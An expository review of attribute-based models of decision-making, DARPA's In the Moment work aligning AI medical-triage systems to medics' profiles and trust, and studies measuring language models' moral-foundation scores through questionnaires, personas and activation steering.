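- Swapping the positions of the two options does not affect the choice.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
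- The effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each alone.

With a technical assumption about the range of possible probabilities, they showed that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if following the formula

P(A over B) = σ(Σ[fᵢ(Aᵢ) − fᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where fᵢ is a curve for attribute i and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in totals into a probability. Straight lines for the curves and a logistic σ give the ordinary logistic formula.

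To allow interactions, they relaxed the last condition for a few chosen attributes, whose levels can change the curves for the others. In tests on kidney choices, they allowed one such attribute per person and picked the one that gave the best predictions on answers set aside for that selection. The data came from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with an average of about 383 answers from each of 15 people in one and 330 from each of 40 in the other. Each person's model was trained on 70% of the answers and tested on the rest. Further tests used five simulated decision-makers who followed known rules and made 1,000 choices each.

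| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cousins and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For real people, the new model was about as accurate as logistic regression, which has fixed weights and no interactions. It outperformed logistic regression on the simulated people, but the researchers had turned interactions off there, so the advantage came from the curves. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that interactions improve predictions of kidney choices. Accuracy near 0.90 may also leave little room for improvement, given how often people contradict themselves.

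The model gives a more detailed description. In the model of one participant, any number of dependents counted about the same, and extra decades of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. A decision tree also found both patterns, but logistic regression missed them. The model was right 78% of the time for this person, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree, and these figures varied by three to five points between random splits of the data.

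This isn't enough evidence to call such a model faithful to how people think. Cousins and colleagues showed that it can recover a known rule, such as that of a simulated person who gave a point for waiting more than six years. But nobody knows the real participants' rules, and the researchers say that user studies still have to test the model's explanations. The model also scores each patient separately, so it can't represent the interviewee who gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar.

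### The number of terms

A model that includes every interaction quickly becomes unmanageable as attributes are added. With n two-level attributes, there are n main effects and n(n − 1)/2 interactions between pairs. Including interactions among three or more attributes brings the total to 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

| Attributes | Main effects | Pairwise interactions | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
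| 9 | 9 | 36 | 511 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

Nine two-level attributes can combine in 512 ways. A model with all 511 terms and a constant has 512 adjustable numbers, one for each combination, so it can fit any set of judgments, just as a lookup table could.

Interactions are also harder to estimate than main effects. We estimate an attribute's overall effect by comparing one half of the answers with the other half. We estimate how much that effect differs between two contexts by comparing two differences, each based on only half of the data. The margin of error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction as big as a main effect takes about four times as many answers, and detecting one half as big takes about sixteen times as many. Someone who tests all 36 pairs at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if none of the attributes interact.

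Researchers can reduce the number of parameters by assuming that most interactions are zero, or by choosing a few on theoretical grounds. Cousins and colleagues use such a restriction. In their first study, each patient had four attributes with three levels each, giving 81 possible patients. A fixed weight for each attribute requires 4 parameters, and a separate curve for each requires 8. Letting one attribute change the curves for the other three raises the total to 20. A separate score for every patient would require 80, because one patient's score can be set to zero.

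### When is it still a few attributes?

The number of attributes alone does not show how simple a model is, since the models with 4, 8, 20 and 80 numbers all use the same four attributes. For prediction, a reasonable test is whether a model needs far fewer numbers than there are cases and predicts cases that were not used to build it. By that standard, a model with 20 numbers for 81 patients is still a decomposition, though a much less simple one than four weights. The four weights would be preferable if they predicted just as well.

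A changing weight causes problems for measurement sooner. If a person ordinarily gives harm a weight of 8 but gives it a weight of 1 in self-defense, they have no single level of concern about harm. As in choice experiments, their average weight would depend on the mix of cases. It would be 4.5 if half the cases involved self-defense and 7.3 if a tenth did. Researchers could report both weights and when each applies, but they could not fairly rank people by one "harm aversion" score unless everyone had judged the same mix of cases.

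Each interaction also needs its own justification. Many people could defend giving harm less weight in self-defense, because the attacker is responsible for the danger. It is harder to see why extra decades of life should matter only for patients without dependents. The participant whose choices fit that rule might have a good reason for it, might have been simplifying a tiring task, or might reject the rule if they saw it written down.

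## What happened when AI systems for medical triage were built on such attributes?

DARPA's In the Moment program applied attribute profiles to medical triage. Since 2023, its researchers have measured how individual medics make hard decisions, built AI systems that try to decide the same way, and tested whether medics would leave such decisions to those systems.

Turek (2024), the program's manager, defines trust in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Engineers more often judge autonomous systems by technical measures such as error rate, but the program concerns decisions on which experts disagree, so there is no agreed right answer against which to count errors. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, give the example of Sunrise Hospital in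 Las Vegas, which received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds after the mass shooting of October 2017. A small team had to decide within hours whom to treat with very limited resources. DARPA (2024) wants algorithms that people would trust to make such decisions independently.

The program's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they would. To test it, the researchers had to work out which features of a person's decisions an algorithm should copy.

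### How the list of attributes changed

The program calls these features key decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as factors that shape how an expert decides a difficult case, apart from competence or expertise, such as values and ways of handling uncertainty. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* uses datasets and methods for detecting people's profiles that two companies, RTX BBN Technologies and Soar Technology, made.

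Hu and colleagues chose the six attributes in their 2024 dataset from earlier psychological research and from interviews with triage experts. The interviews used cognitive task analysis, in which researchers ask experts to describe the cues and steps behind their decisions.

| Attribute | What a person with a high score does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |
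| Moral desert | Favors patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers options whose outcomes vary less | 8 |
| Fairness | Values no one more for their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when this wastes time or effort | 3 |

Cohn and colleagues worked from attributes they suspected would matter, and compared them with established psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules. Advised by a retired army doctor, they began with willingness to deny care, concern for patients' later quality of life, and concern for the mission. In a small internal test they tried three others, which they called maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values. Their later studies used only quality of life and "volume of life", the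 priority someone gives to saving as many people as possible.

The program's evaluation team then settled on four attributes. McVay and colleagues define them by how far someone prioritizes:

- patients who are not to blame for the situation (merit focus)
- patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit (affiliation focus)
- the medic's own safety when there is danger (personal safety)
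- looking for more casualties over treating the current ones (search or stay)

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial using the program's methods. The trial kept merit focus and affiliation focus but replaced the other two attributes with quality and quantity of life, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

Some of these changes look like improvements. In the 2024 dataset, a medic could get a low fairness score either by judging patients' past actions or by favoring the medic's own group, and merit focus and affiliation focus now separate those two tendencies. Search or stay resembles continuing care, and quantity of life resembles utilitarianism. Protocol focus has no counterpart in the later tests, although rule-following was one of Turek's examples of an attribute.

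DARPA acknowledges that there is no standard list and wants researchers to find attributes that predict trust in many kinds of decision. That is a sensible goal for building systems that people will use. But selecting attributes this way would exclude one that strongly affects whom medics treat but not whom they trust. It can also produce false positives. If researchers tested ten attributes unrelated to trust at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one seemed to predict it. They would need to retest the selected attributes on new people.

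### Can a language model follow an attribute?

Hu and colleagues first tested whether language models could follow one attribute at a time. They gave a model the definition of an attribute, a description of how people high or low on it behave, and a scenario. To make the results more stable, they collected five answers under the "high" instruction and five under the "low" one. If the target was high, each answer under the high instruction counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer under the low instruction as a vote against it.

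Without instructions, the largest model, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave the high answer about half the time. Instructions raised its accuracy to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones, and voting raised it further to 83% and 86%. Falcon-7B, a smaller model, hardly improved.

Ravichandran and colleagues later tested four newer open models with instructions but without the voting step. The models averaged between 66% and 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the target. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 7 billion. The figures for single attributes are rough because the dataset is small. For example, protocol focus has three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so one answer changes its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

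The scenarios were written so that the labels would be obvious to anyone who understood the definitions. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognize which answer fits a definition, but not that it decides as a medic would, because the answer key contains no medics' choices.

A model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced colleague have six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or split them, giving the medic's three a high chance and the colleague's three a low one. The answer key labels the second plan as high risk aversion.

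That label makes sense if, for example, "moderate" means 50%, "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%. Both plans then save three people on average, but if the casualties' fates are independent, the number of survivors varies less under the second plan (a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.2). When the researchers told Llama 2 to be risk-averse, it chose the second plan. But the reason it gave, that treating everyone together would probably lower the overall survival rate, is closer to the dataset's definition of utilitarianism.

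### Measuring a medic's profile

To match a system to a person, the researchers also had to measure the person's attributes. Cohn and colleagues wrote short triage questions, which they call probes. In one probe for volume of life, a combat medic has two casualties and five options. People who score high favor the casualty more likely to survive, and people who score low favor the one in more critical condition.

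The researchers represented each person's scores as a distribution, using a method called kernel density estimation. It replaces each score with a small hill and adds the hills together to make a smooth curve. They then compared a person's curve with an AI system's using Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the system's and M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

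where the sums cover all possible scores. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a medic gives low, medium and high answers 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, and a system gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. M is then 40%, 20% and 40%, and the divergence is 0.15.

A distribution contains information that an average loses. Someone who always gives a medium answer and someone who alternates between the two extremes can both average 0.5, but the divergence between their distributions is 1. In the internal test, single-number targets typically produced alignment scores between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems the researchers had designed to match the target. Using distributions as targets spread the scores out more.

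Comparing distributions still ignores which answer was given to which probe. Suppose a medic gives the high answer to the first three of six probes and the low answer to the last three, and a system does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, so the divergence is 0, even though they disagree on every probe.

The studies also used too few probes. Cohn and colleagues thought they needed 30 to 50 per scenario but used about 12 for each attribute in one study and 6 in the next. Suppose a medic gives the high answer 60% of the time in the long run. The share of high answers in a test will typically be off by 20 percentage points with 6 probes, 14 with 12, 9 with 30 and 7 with 50. Smoothing the answers into a curve can't make up for having so few.

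To learn more from each answer, the team later had a larger group complete both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios. They used the results to estimate how likely people at each level of an attribute were to give each answer, and could then infer a new person's level from a few answers. This replaces experts' fixed scores with evidence about who gives which answer, but it assumes that an answer means the same thing for the new person as it did for the larger group.

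### Choosing the option nearest a target

The program's developers built two kinds of AI decision-maker. One uses case-based reasoning, which means it looks up earlier decisions that people with similar profiles made about similar patients, then adapts them. The other uses a language model. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compares the two approaches outside medicine.

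Adams and colleagues, who work at the software company Kitware, use the language model as a judge. For each attribute, they give it a definition, all the possible responses, and five similar examples that already have scores. The model writes down its reasoning and then scores every response from 0 to 1. The researchers can repeat this five times and average the scores. A separate calculation then finds each response's distance from the alignment target,

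d = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …],

where s₁ is the response's score on the first attribute and t₁ is the target for it. The system chooses the response with the smallest distance.

The distance rule makes the choice, not the language model. This matters because models tend to choose responses that score high on moral attributes, and instructions alone often fail to make them choose low-scoring ones. The distance rule worked much better for low targets. The researchers could also store the scores and reuse them for a person with a different profile.

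A target can look like a list of weights, but the distance rule isn't a weighted sum. With a target of 0.7 and 0.3, a response with exactly those scores beats one that scores 1 on both attributes, which would win if the numbers were weights. Expanding the square shows how the two rules are related:

d² = Σsᵢ² − 2Σtᵢsᵢ + Σtᵢ².

The last term is the same for every response, so the system in effect chooses the response with the highest value of

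Σtᵢsᵢ − ½Σsᵢ².

The first part is a weighted sum with the targets as weights, and the second is a penalty for high scores. The two rules agree when the penalty is the same for every response, as when one response scores 1 and 0 and the other scores 0 and 1.

The distance rule is still additive in the sense of Debreu's theorem, because d² is a sum with one separate term for each attribute. Each term falls as the score approaches its target and rises again beyond it. Because the terms are separate, the rule can't represent interactions between attributes, as when a medic considers blame only if the injuries are minor.

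Penalizing a high score makes sense if the target describes a person's style, because a system can then show more of an attribute than the person does. A medic with a moderate concern for personal safety wouldn't want a system that always runs toward gunfire, or one that always waits for the police. Cohn and colleagues use profiles this way, to describe how someone tends to decide.

The defense fails when one option is simply better than another. Suppose two plans differ only in how many people they save. One saves five and scores 1.0 on volume of life, and the other saves three and scores 0.6. With a target of 0.6, the distance rule picks the plan that saves three. Scenario writers can avoid such cases by offering only real trade-offs, but medics in the field will meet them. A system could first discard every plan that is worse for someone and better for no one.

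The rule can also exaggerate a mild tendency. If a scenario has one answer that scores 0 on merit focus and one that scores 1, any target above 0.5 selects the one that scores 1. A medic who gives the high-merit answer 60% of the time and one who gives it 95% of the time would both get a system that always gives it. Answers with intermediate scores reduce the problem. Choosing at random in the medic's proportions would reproduce the overall pattern, but the system would then treat identical patients differently for no reason.

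The instructions in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* work differently because they set the relative weight of errors. If a hospital says that missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a system is never rated worse for reducing one kind of error without increasing the other.

### How accurately did the method hit its targets?

Adams and colleagues tested the distance rule on chatbots' answers to moral questions from Reddit. Three crowd workers had linked each answer to rules about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity, and judged whether the answer agreed with those rules. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the system picked the answer whose labels were closest to the target. The table shows average accuracy over 60 targets with one to six attributes.

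| Language model | Target stated in the instructions | Scores and distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |

The method did better than instructions alone and better than guessing between two answers, which would be right half the time, but it still missed the target in about two out of five cases. A much larger model made almost no difference here, although it raised accuracy from 59% to 68% on a second dataset, which covered the quality of chatbot answers.

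The labels may be part of the reason. For loyalty, for example, each worker's judgment counted as +1 if an answer agreed with a rule about loyalty, −1 if it disagreed, and 0 if it took no side or loyalty was not involved. The researchers added the three workers' judgments and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. An answer that has nothing to do with loyalty therefore scores 0.5, the same as an answer judged +1 by one worker, −1 by another and 0 by the third. A target of 0.5 could describe either someone who is moderately loyal or someone who wants answers in which loyalty doesn't come up.

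Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later version that also predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case. This could fix the problem if the system ignores attributes that don't apply. Kitware (2025) presented the scoring method for medical triage, which is closer to the program's purpose than questions from Reddit.

### Did matching profiles increase trust?

Cohn and colleagues ran three studies over 12 months. In the first, ten people, some with medical training and some without, answered questions in three scenarios. Experts scored the answers on denial of care, quality of life and mission, and the scores formed clusters. The researchers took this as evidence that people have distinct styles. But each point in their plot was a single answer, so differences between the questions could have produced some of the clustering.

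The second study was the first real test of the hypothesis. Thirty-two military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics saw decisions from anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system. How closely a system matched a participant on either volume or quality of life did not significantly predict trust. The researchers blamed the small number of probes and said that participants had often been unsure how to apply their own priorities to the scenarios.

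For the third study, the researchers cut the number of probes to six, added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries, showed participants the options the system had rejected, and tried a new way of estimating distributions. This time, a closer match on volume of life predicted both trust and delegation, while quality of life still gave weak or inconsistent results. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the method based on a larger group, both attributes predicted trust.

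These results are encouraging, but so many things changed at once that we can't tell which one made the difference. The injury scores may have helped by giving participants a clear basis for volume-of-life decisions, while nothing similar helped with quality of life. The researchers developed the final scoring method after the earlier one failed for quality of life, so that result needs a test on new participants.

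Smith and colleagues show how much trust comes from simple agreement, without measuring any attributes. They asked 263 civilians with no medical training to make triage choices, then showed them a decision-maker who made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement correlated with trust at 0.22 among people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, and at 0.15 among those recruited on Reddit. Some statements in the trust survey were about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach, which probably raised the correlations.

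Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented early work from the program in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025), an IEEE conference paper. The program's main conclusion is the title of a later journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

McVay and colleagues give the most detailed figures, from 64 military medical personnel. The team measured each participant's attributes and chose the available targets that matched them best and worst. Participants then rated systems aligned with each of those targets and a baseline system with no target. A closer match correlated with trust at 0.22 when the systems followed one attribute and at 0.23 when they followed several. Squaring these correlations shows that the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

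The correlations are about as large as those Smith and colleagues got from agreement alone. The two studies used different people and procedures, so this doesn't prove that attribute profiles add nothing. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a profile still predicts trust among systems that agree with the participant equally often. The evaluation team also showed people systems chosen to be as similar to them and as different from them as possible, so the correlation would probably be lower among systems that differed less.

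Participants who had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The program's second phase began in April 2025, and Kitware gives its goal as 85%, up from 60%. The match decides most of the choices even though it explains so little of the variation in trust. Suppose one medic rates the aligned system 4.6 and the baseline 4.4, while a more skeptical medic rates them 2.2 and 2.0. Both would choose the aligned system, although most of the variation in their ratings comes from how trusting they are.

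The 85% does not show that each medic needs a individually tailored system. The baseline may differ from nearly all medics, and a system aligned with the average medic might then do just as well. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline systems was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores, which fits that possibility. A fairer test would have each medic choose between a system with their own profile and one with the average profile.

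### Do the scores measure stable traits?

Most of the program's scenarios isolate one attribute, because that makes answers easier to score. Some mix attributes, as real cases do. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the clerk he shot is inside in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. The answer key labels taking the robber as high in continuing care.

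Someone could also choose the robber because they think it's unfair to hold a patient's crimes against them. Llama 2 gave both reasons when the researchers told it to value continuing care. A person who chose the robber only out of fairness would wrongly get credit for valuing continuing care.

Measuring attributes separately also doesn't show which one takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a medic has a target of 0.8 on both merit focus and affiliation focus. The medic can treat a comrade who started a fight (0.1 on merit and 0.9 on affiliation) or a blameless stranger (0.9 and 0.1). Both options are 0.71 from the target, so the distance rule doesn't favor either, although the medic may have a firm opinion. Researchers could ask the medic about such conflicts directly. They could also measure how much medical need the medic would overlook for merit and how much for affiliation, and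 compare the two amounts.

McVay and colleagues report that systems aligned with several attributes at once matched their targets better than the baseline did. The targets included real participants' profiles on all four attributes. This shows that a system can follow a profile with several attributes, but not whether the profile describes how the person resolves conflicts.

The evaluation team also tested whether desktop scores predict what people do in virtual reality, where they can move around freely and face threats. This is a better test of a trait than more questions of the same kind. Cohn and colleagues claim that a medic who switches from treating the most survivable patients to treating the most critical ones can be expressing the same trait throughout, and that claim would have real support if the desktop score predicted when the switch would come. McVay and colleagues list effects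 on treatment order, evacuation decisions, patient tagging, how close people stayed to others, and responses to threats. They don't give the size of these effects, so it is unclear how well the scores predict behavior.

Dstl's trial followed a similar plan. British medics answered desktop scenarios, then took part in simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose attributes either matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterward that the medic was an AI system. Dstl described the trial in March 2026 without reporting results.

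The program's second phase also covers cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the trade-offs there as being between keeping data confidential, accurate and available. These are criteria for judging options, unlike merit focus, which is a trait of a person. If traits shape decisions in every field, as Cohn and colleagues hold, a person's triage scores should help predict some of their choices in cyber defense. Risk aversion might carry over, but it is hard to see how affiliation with a patient's military unit would.

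### Which differences matter to people?

A distance score treats equal gaps on different attributes as equally serious. Suppose a medic scores 0.5 on personal safety and 0.2 on affiliation focus. A system that scores 0.8 and 0.2 is more cautious than the medic, while one that scores 0.5 and 0.5 is more inclined to favor the medic's own unit. Both are 0.3 away from the medic, but the medic might happily work with a more cautious colleague and refuse to work with one who favors their own unit.

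Giving affiliation a larger weight in the distance formula would help, and Adams and colleagues suggest weighted objectives as future work. But the formula would still penalize differences in both directions equally, and the medic might object to only one. They might welcome a system that is less partial than they are but reject one that is more partial.

People may also have tendencies they wouldn't want a machine to copy. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* describes doctors who supported their army's mission and had formed close bonds with its soldiers. Some said they would favor French casualties over foreign ones if they had to choose. Yet the doctors also treated detainees impartially, on the principle that suffering deserves the same response in every patient. A system's affiliation focus would be high if it copied the preference for compatriots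 and zero if it copied the principle of impartiality.

Cohn and colleagues treat the alignment score as a measure of how trustworthy a system is. By that definition, a system that shares a medic's bias is more trustworthy to that medic. The researchers warn that a system aligned with someone who cares strongly about quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They recommend keeping personal profiles within the limits of medical doctrine and ethics.

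One way to do that is to exclude every option that breaks a rule and then pick the nearest remaining option. If a rule required treating patients strictly by medical need, merit focus and affiliation focus could affect a choice only between patients with equal needs.

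## Do a few dimensions describe language models and the preferences they learn from?

In the triage systems, language models scored options on moral attributes. Researchers have also scored the models themselves, mostly with questionnaires written for people. Any model that answers with numbers gets a profile, but the profile describes the model's values only if the questions measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

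### How models' profiles differ

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong each of 116 short descriptions of possible wrongdoing was, from 0 to 4. In one description, which tests loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for an earlier study.

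On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

A low loyalty score may reflect a concern for honesty rather than indifference to loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these scenarios, and developers train models to be honest. The employee's joke, for example, is disloyal but presumably true, so a concern for honesty could explain a lenient rating.

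Kirgis also checked whether the models' scores on different foundations vary together as people's do, which bears on construct validity. Loyalty, authority and purity scores did vary together, but care scores varied with authority and purity rather than with fairness. Kirgis counts this as some support for using the foundations to describe models. The support is thin because models from the same company share much of their training, so the 21 models are not independent respondents. If some companies train their models to condemn anything offensive, that alone would make care and purity scores correlate.

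### Does the model answer the question?

A model can get a human-looking score while barely responding to the questions. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to six open models and scored each answer using the probabilities the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6. The questionnaire includes two control questions with obvious answers, and 92% of the human respondents passed a check based on them. Three of the models fell far short of passing, including both that specialize in Norwegian. Yet their average scores were close to the Norwegian averages on every foundation, because their answers hardly depended on the question.

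A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check 99% of the time when 1 was the low end of the scale but only 30% when 1 was the high end. It seems to have followed the position of the digits rather than their meaning. Only two models passed with the scale in either order, and even their profiles changed when the order did. These reliability problems need to be resolved before the scores can be interpreted.

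Andersen and Dichas compared models with the Norwegians using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a profile is from the human average and gives less weight to gaps in directions where people vary a lot. The squared distance for Gemma 4, a Google model, was 5.42 with one order of the scale and 2.80 with the other. The respondents' own squared distances must average about 5, because the measure averages to the number of scores in the profile. Gemma was therefore about as far from the average as a typical Norwegian respondent with the first order, and closer with the second.

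### Personas

Developers and users often tell a model to play a character. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much this changes its moral scores. They had 15 models answer the MFQ as each of 100 characters and asked every question ten times. They then compared how much the same character's answers varied across repeats with how much the average answers varied across characters.

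Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, hardly ever changed a character's answer when retested. Its answers had a typical standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with about 0.3 for the least consistent models. Changing the character had a much larger effect, with a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 depending on the model. A model can therefore be extremely reliable by the usual retest standard even though its score depends mostly on the character it is instructed to play.

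Costa and colleagues found that a model's family explained 96% of the differences in consistency (on a logarithmic scale). They infer that consistency comes mainly from post-training, in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. But models in one family usually share much of their earlier training too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

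Role-play doesn't prove that a model has no values of its own, since a human actor could also fill in the questionnaire in character and still have moral views. We can check the actor's out-of-character answers against how the actor lives. The equivalent check for a model is whether its answers without a persona predict its decisions without a persona.

Personas can also make a model look more human than it should. Andersen and Dichas told their models to answer as a Norwegian survey respondent, which cut Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average from 3.65 to 2.05, averaged over the two orders of the scale. The instructions mentioned no foundations, but they described a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians, which amounts to asking for average answers. Gemma's answers were closer to the average than most real Norwegians' answers are likely to be.

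The same persona raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%. It changed both whether the model responded to the questions and which answers it gave. Andersen and Dichas connect this to a warning by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues about "cognitive phantoms", traits that seem to appear in a model's test scores although nothing in the model corresponds to them.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether personas reproduce differences between countries. He had six open models answer the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, as people from 19 countries, with 50 runs for each combination of model and country. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 questions, while Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34. A significant difference means that the persona changed the answers, but not necessarily in the right direction.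 Llama 3.1 8B made countries look more alike on authority and loyalty than they are. Larger models were not always better. The simulated Japanese answers were on average the furthest from the real ones.

If a model's simulated answers understate how much Egyptians and the Irish disagree about purity, a researcher can't use them in place of a survey to compare the two groups, even if they match the average of all the countries well.

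### Languages and decisions

Andersen and Dichas describe a 2025 study in which Meltem Aksoy gave models the MFQ-2 in eight languages and found that their profiles also varied with the language of the questions. The models may have learned different values from texts in each language, or the translated questions may not mean quite the same thing.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at judgments of concrete cases instead, testing 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. In one dataset, native speakers of each language had judged the dilemmas. The models matched the majority's judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation could not explain these differences, because the judgments came from native speakers.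 Disagreement among those speakers could explain part of the gap, since no model can reliably match the majority when speakers are closely divided.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where the model reasoned most often about duties.

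A questionnaire score may not predict such decisions. Kirgis cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, which found that models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were inconsistent with their ratings of concrete violations. The study tested models that are now old, and it asked them to rate violations rather than choose what to do.

Farid and colleagues come closer to decisions, but their test is indirect. They checked whether the native speakers' MFQ-2 foundation scores predicted what the models chose in the same dilemmas. Care scores had no significant effect in any of the six languages, and no foundation had a significant effect in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness had a negative effect in English and a positive one in Spanish. Because the scores came from people, not the models, this mainly shows that the models did not reproduce a link between a community's values and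 its choices. To test a model's own profile, researchers would have to give the same model both the questionnaire and the dilemmas. Even if that link were weak, models would not differ from people in this respect, because people's general moral scores also predict their behavior poorly.

### Moral directions inside a model

Another approach is to look at how a model represents morality internally. As a language model reads a text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used these numbers to look for the five original foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For loyalty, the steps are as follows:

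1. Give the model about 200 short scenarios about disloyalty, and record its activations at the last token, the last piece of text it reads.
2. Do the same with scenarios about other foundations, or about breaches of social convention.
3. Average each set of activations and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a linear direction, a fixed pattern of changes in the activations that separates disloyalty from the rest. Suppose a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for disloyalty and (1, 1) for everything else. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction uses only the first activation. A new text with activations (2.5, 4) would therefore score 2.5 for loyalty.

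The researchers tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. The directions separated labeled posts from comparison posts for all five foundations, even in models that had only learned to predict text. The separation was sometimes slight. The paper's lower bound for the chance that a labeled post outscores a comparison post is 0.55, and guessing would give 0.50. Authority was usually the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest.

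The paper treats these separate directions as evidence for several moral foundations and against the theory that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. That inference is weak because the researchers sorted the scenarios by foundation first. The same subtraction would yield separate directions for cruelty to children and cruelty to animals, or any other topics that people write about in different words. All of the directions could exist even if people condemn all these acts because of perceived harm.

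The researchers also divided the foundations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one Llama model, care split into some features for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

### Does moving one foundation move the others?

Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation that *Tracing Moral Foundations* tested, adding a foundation's direction raised the foundation's MFQ-2 score roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting it lowered the score. This is stronger evidence of validity than a correlation, because Borsboom and colleagues' strict definition requires causation, and here changing the model's activations changed the score.

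But a direction that made the model agree with every statement on the MFQ-2 would also pass this test, so the change inside the model might not be a change in loyalty. To rule that out, researchers have to check that the model's scores on the other foundations don't change.

Unless two directions are at right angles, adding a multiple of one shifts the activations along the other as well. For example, if the loyalty and authority directions each have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, adding 5 units of the loyalty direction also moves the activations 3 units along the authority direction.

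Andersen and Dichas measured the side effects in Gemma 4. They made their loyalty direction from the difference between two sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added five times that difference at one layer. The table shows how Gemma's scores changed on the questionnaire's scale of 6 to 36. The last column gives the change we would expect if the foundations moved together as they do among the Norwegian respondents, calculated from the human correlations and standard deviations.

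| Foundation | Change in Gemma's score | Change expected from human data |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Authority | +8.4 | +3.7 |
| Purity | +5.9 | +4.0 |
| Care | −7.7 | +1.9 |
| Fairness | −7.8 | +1.4 |

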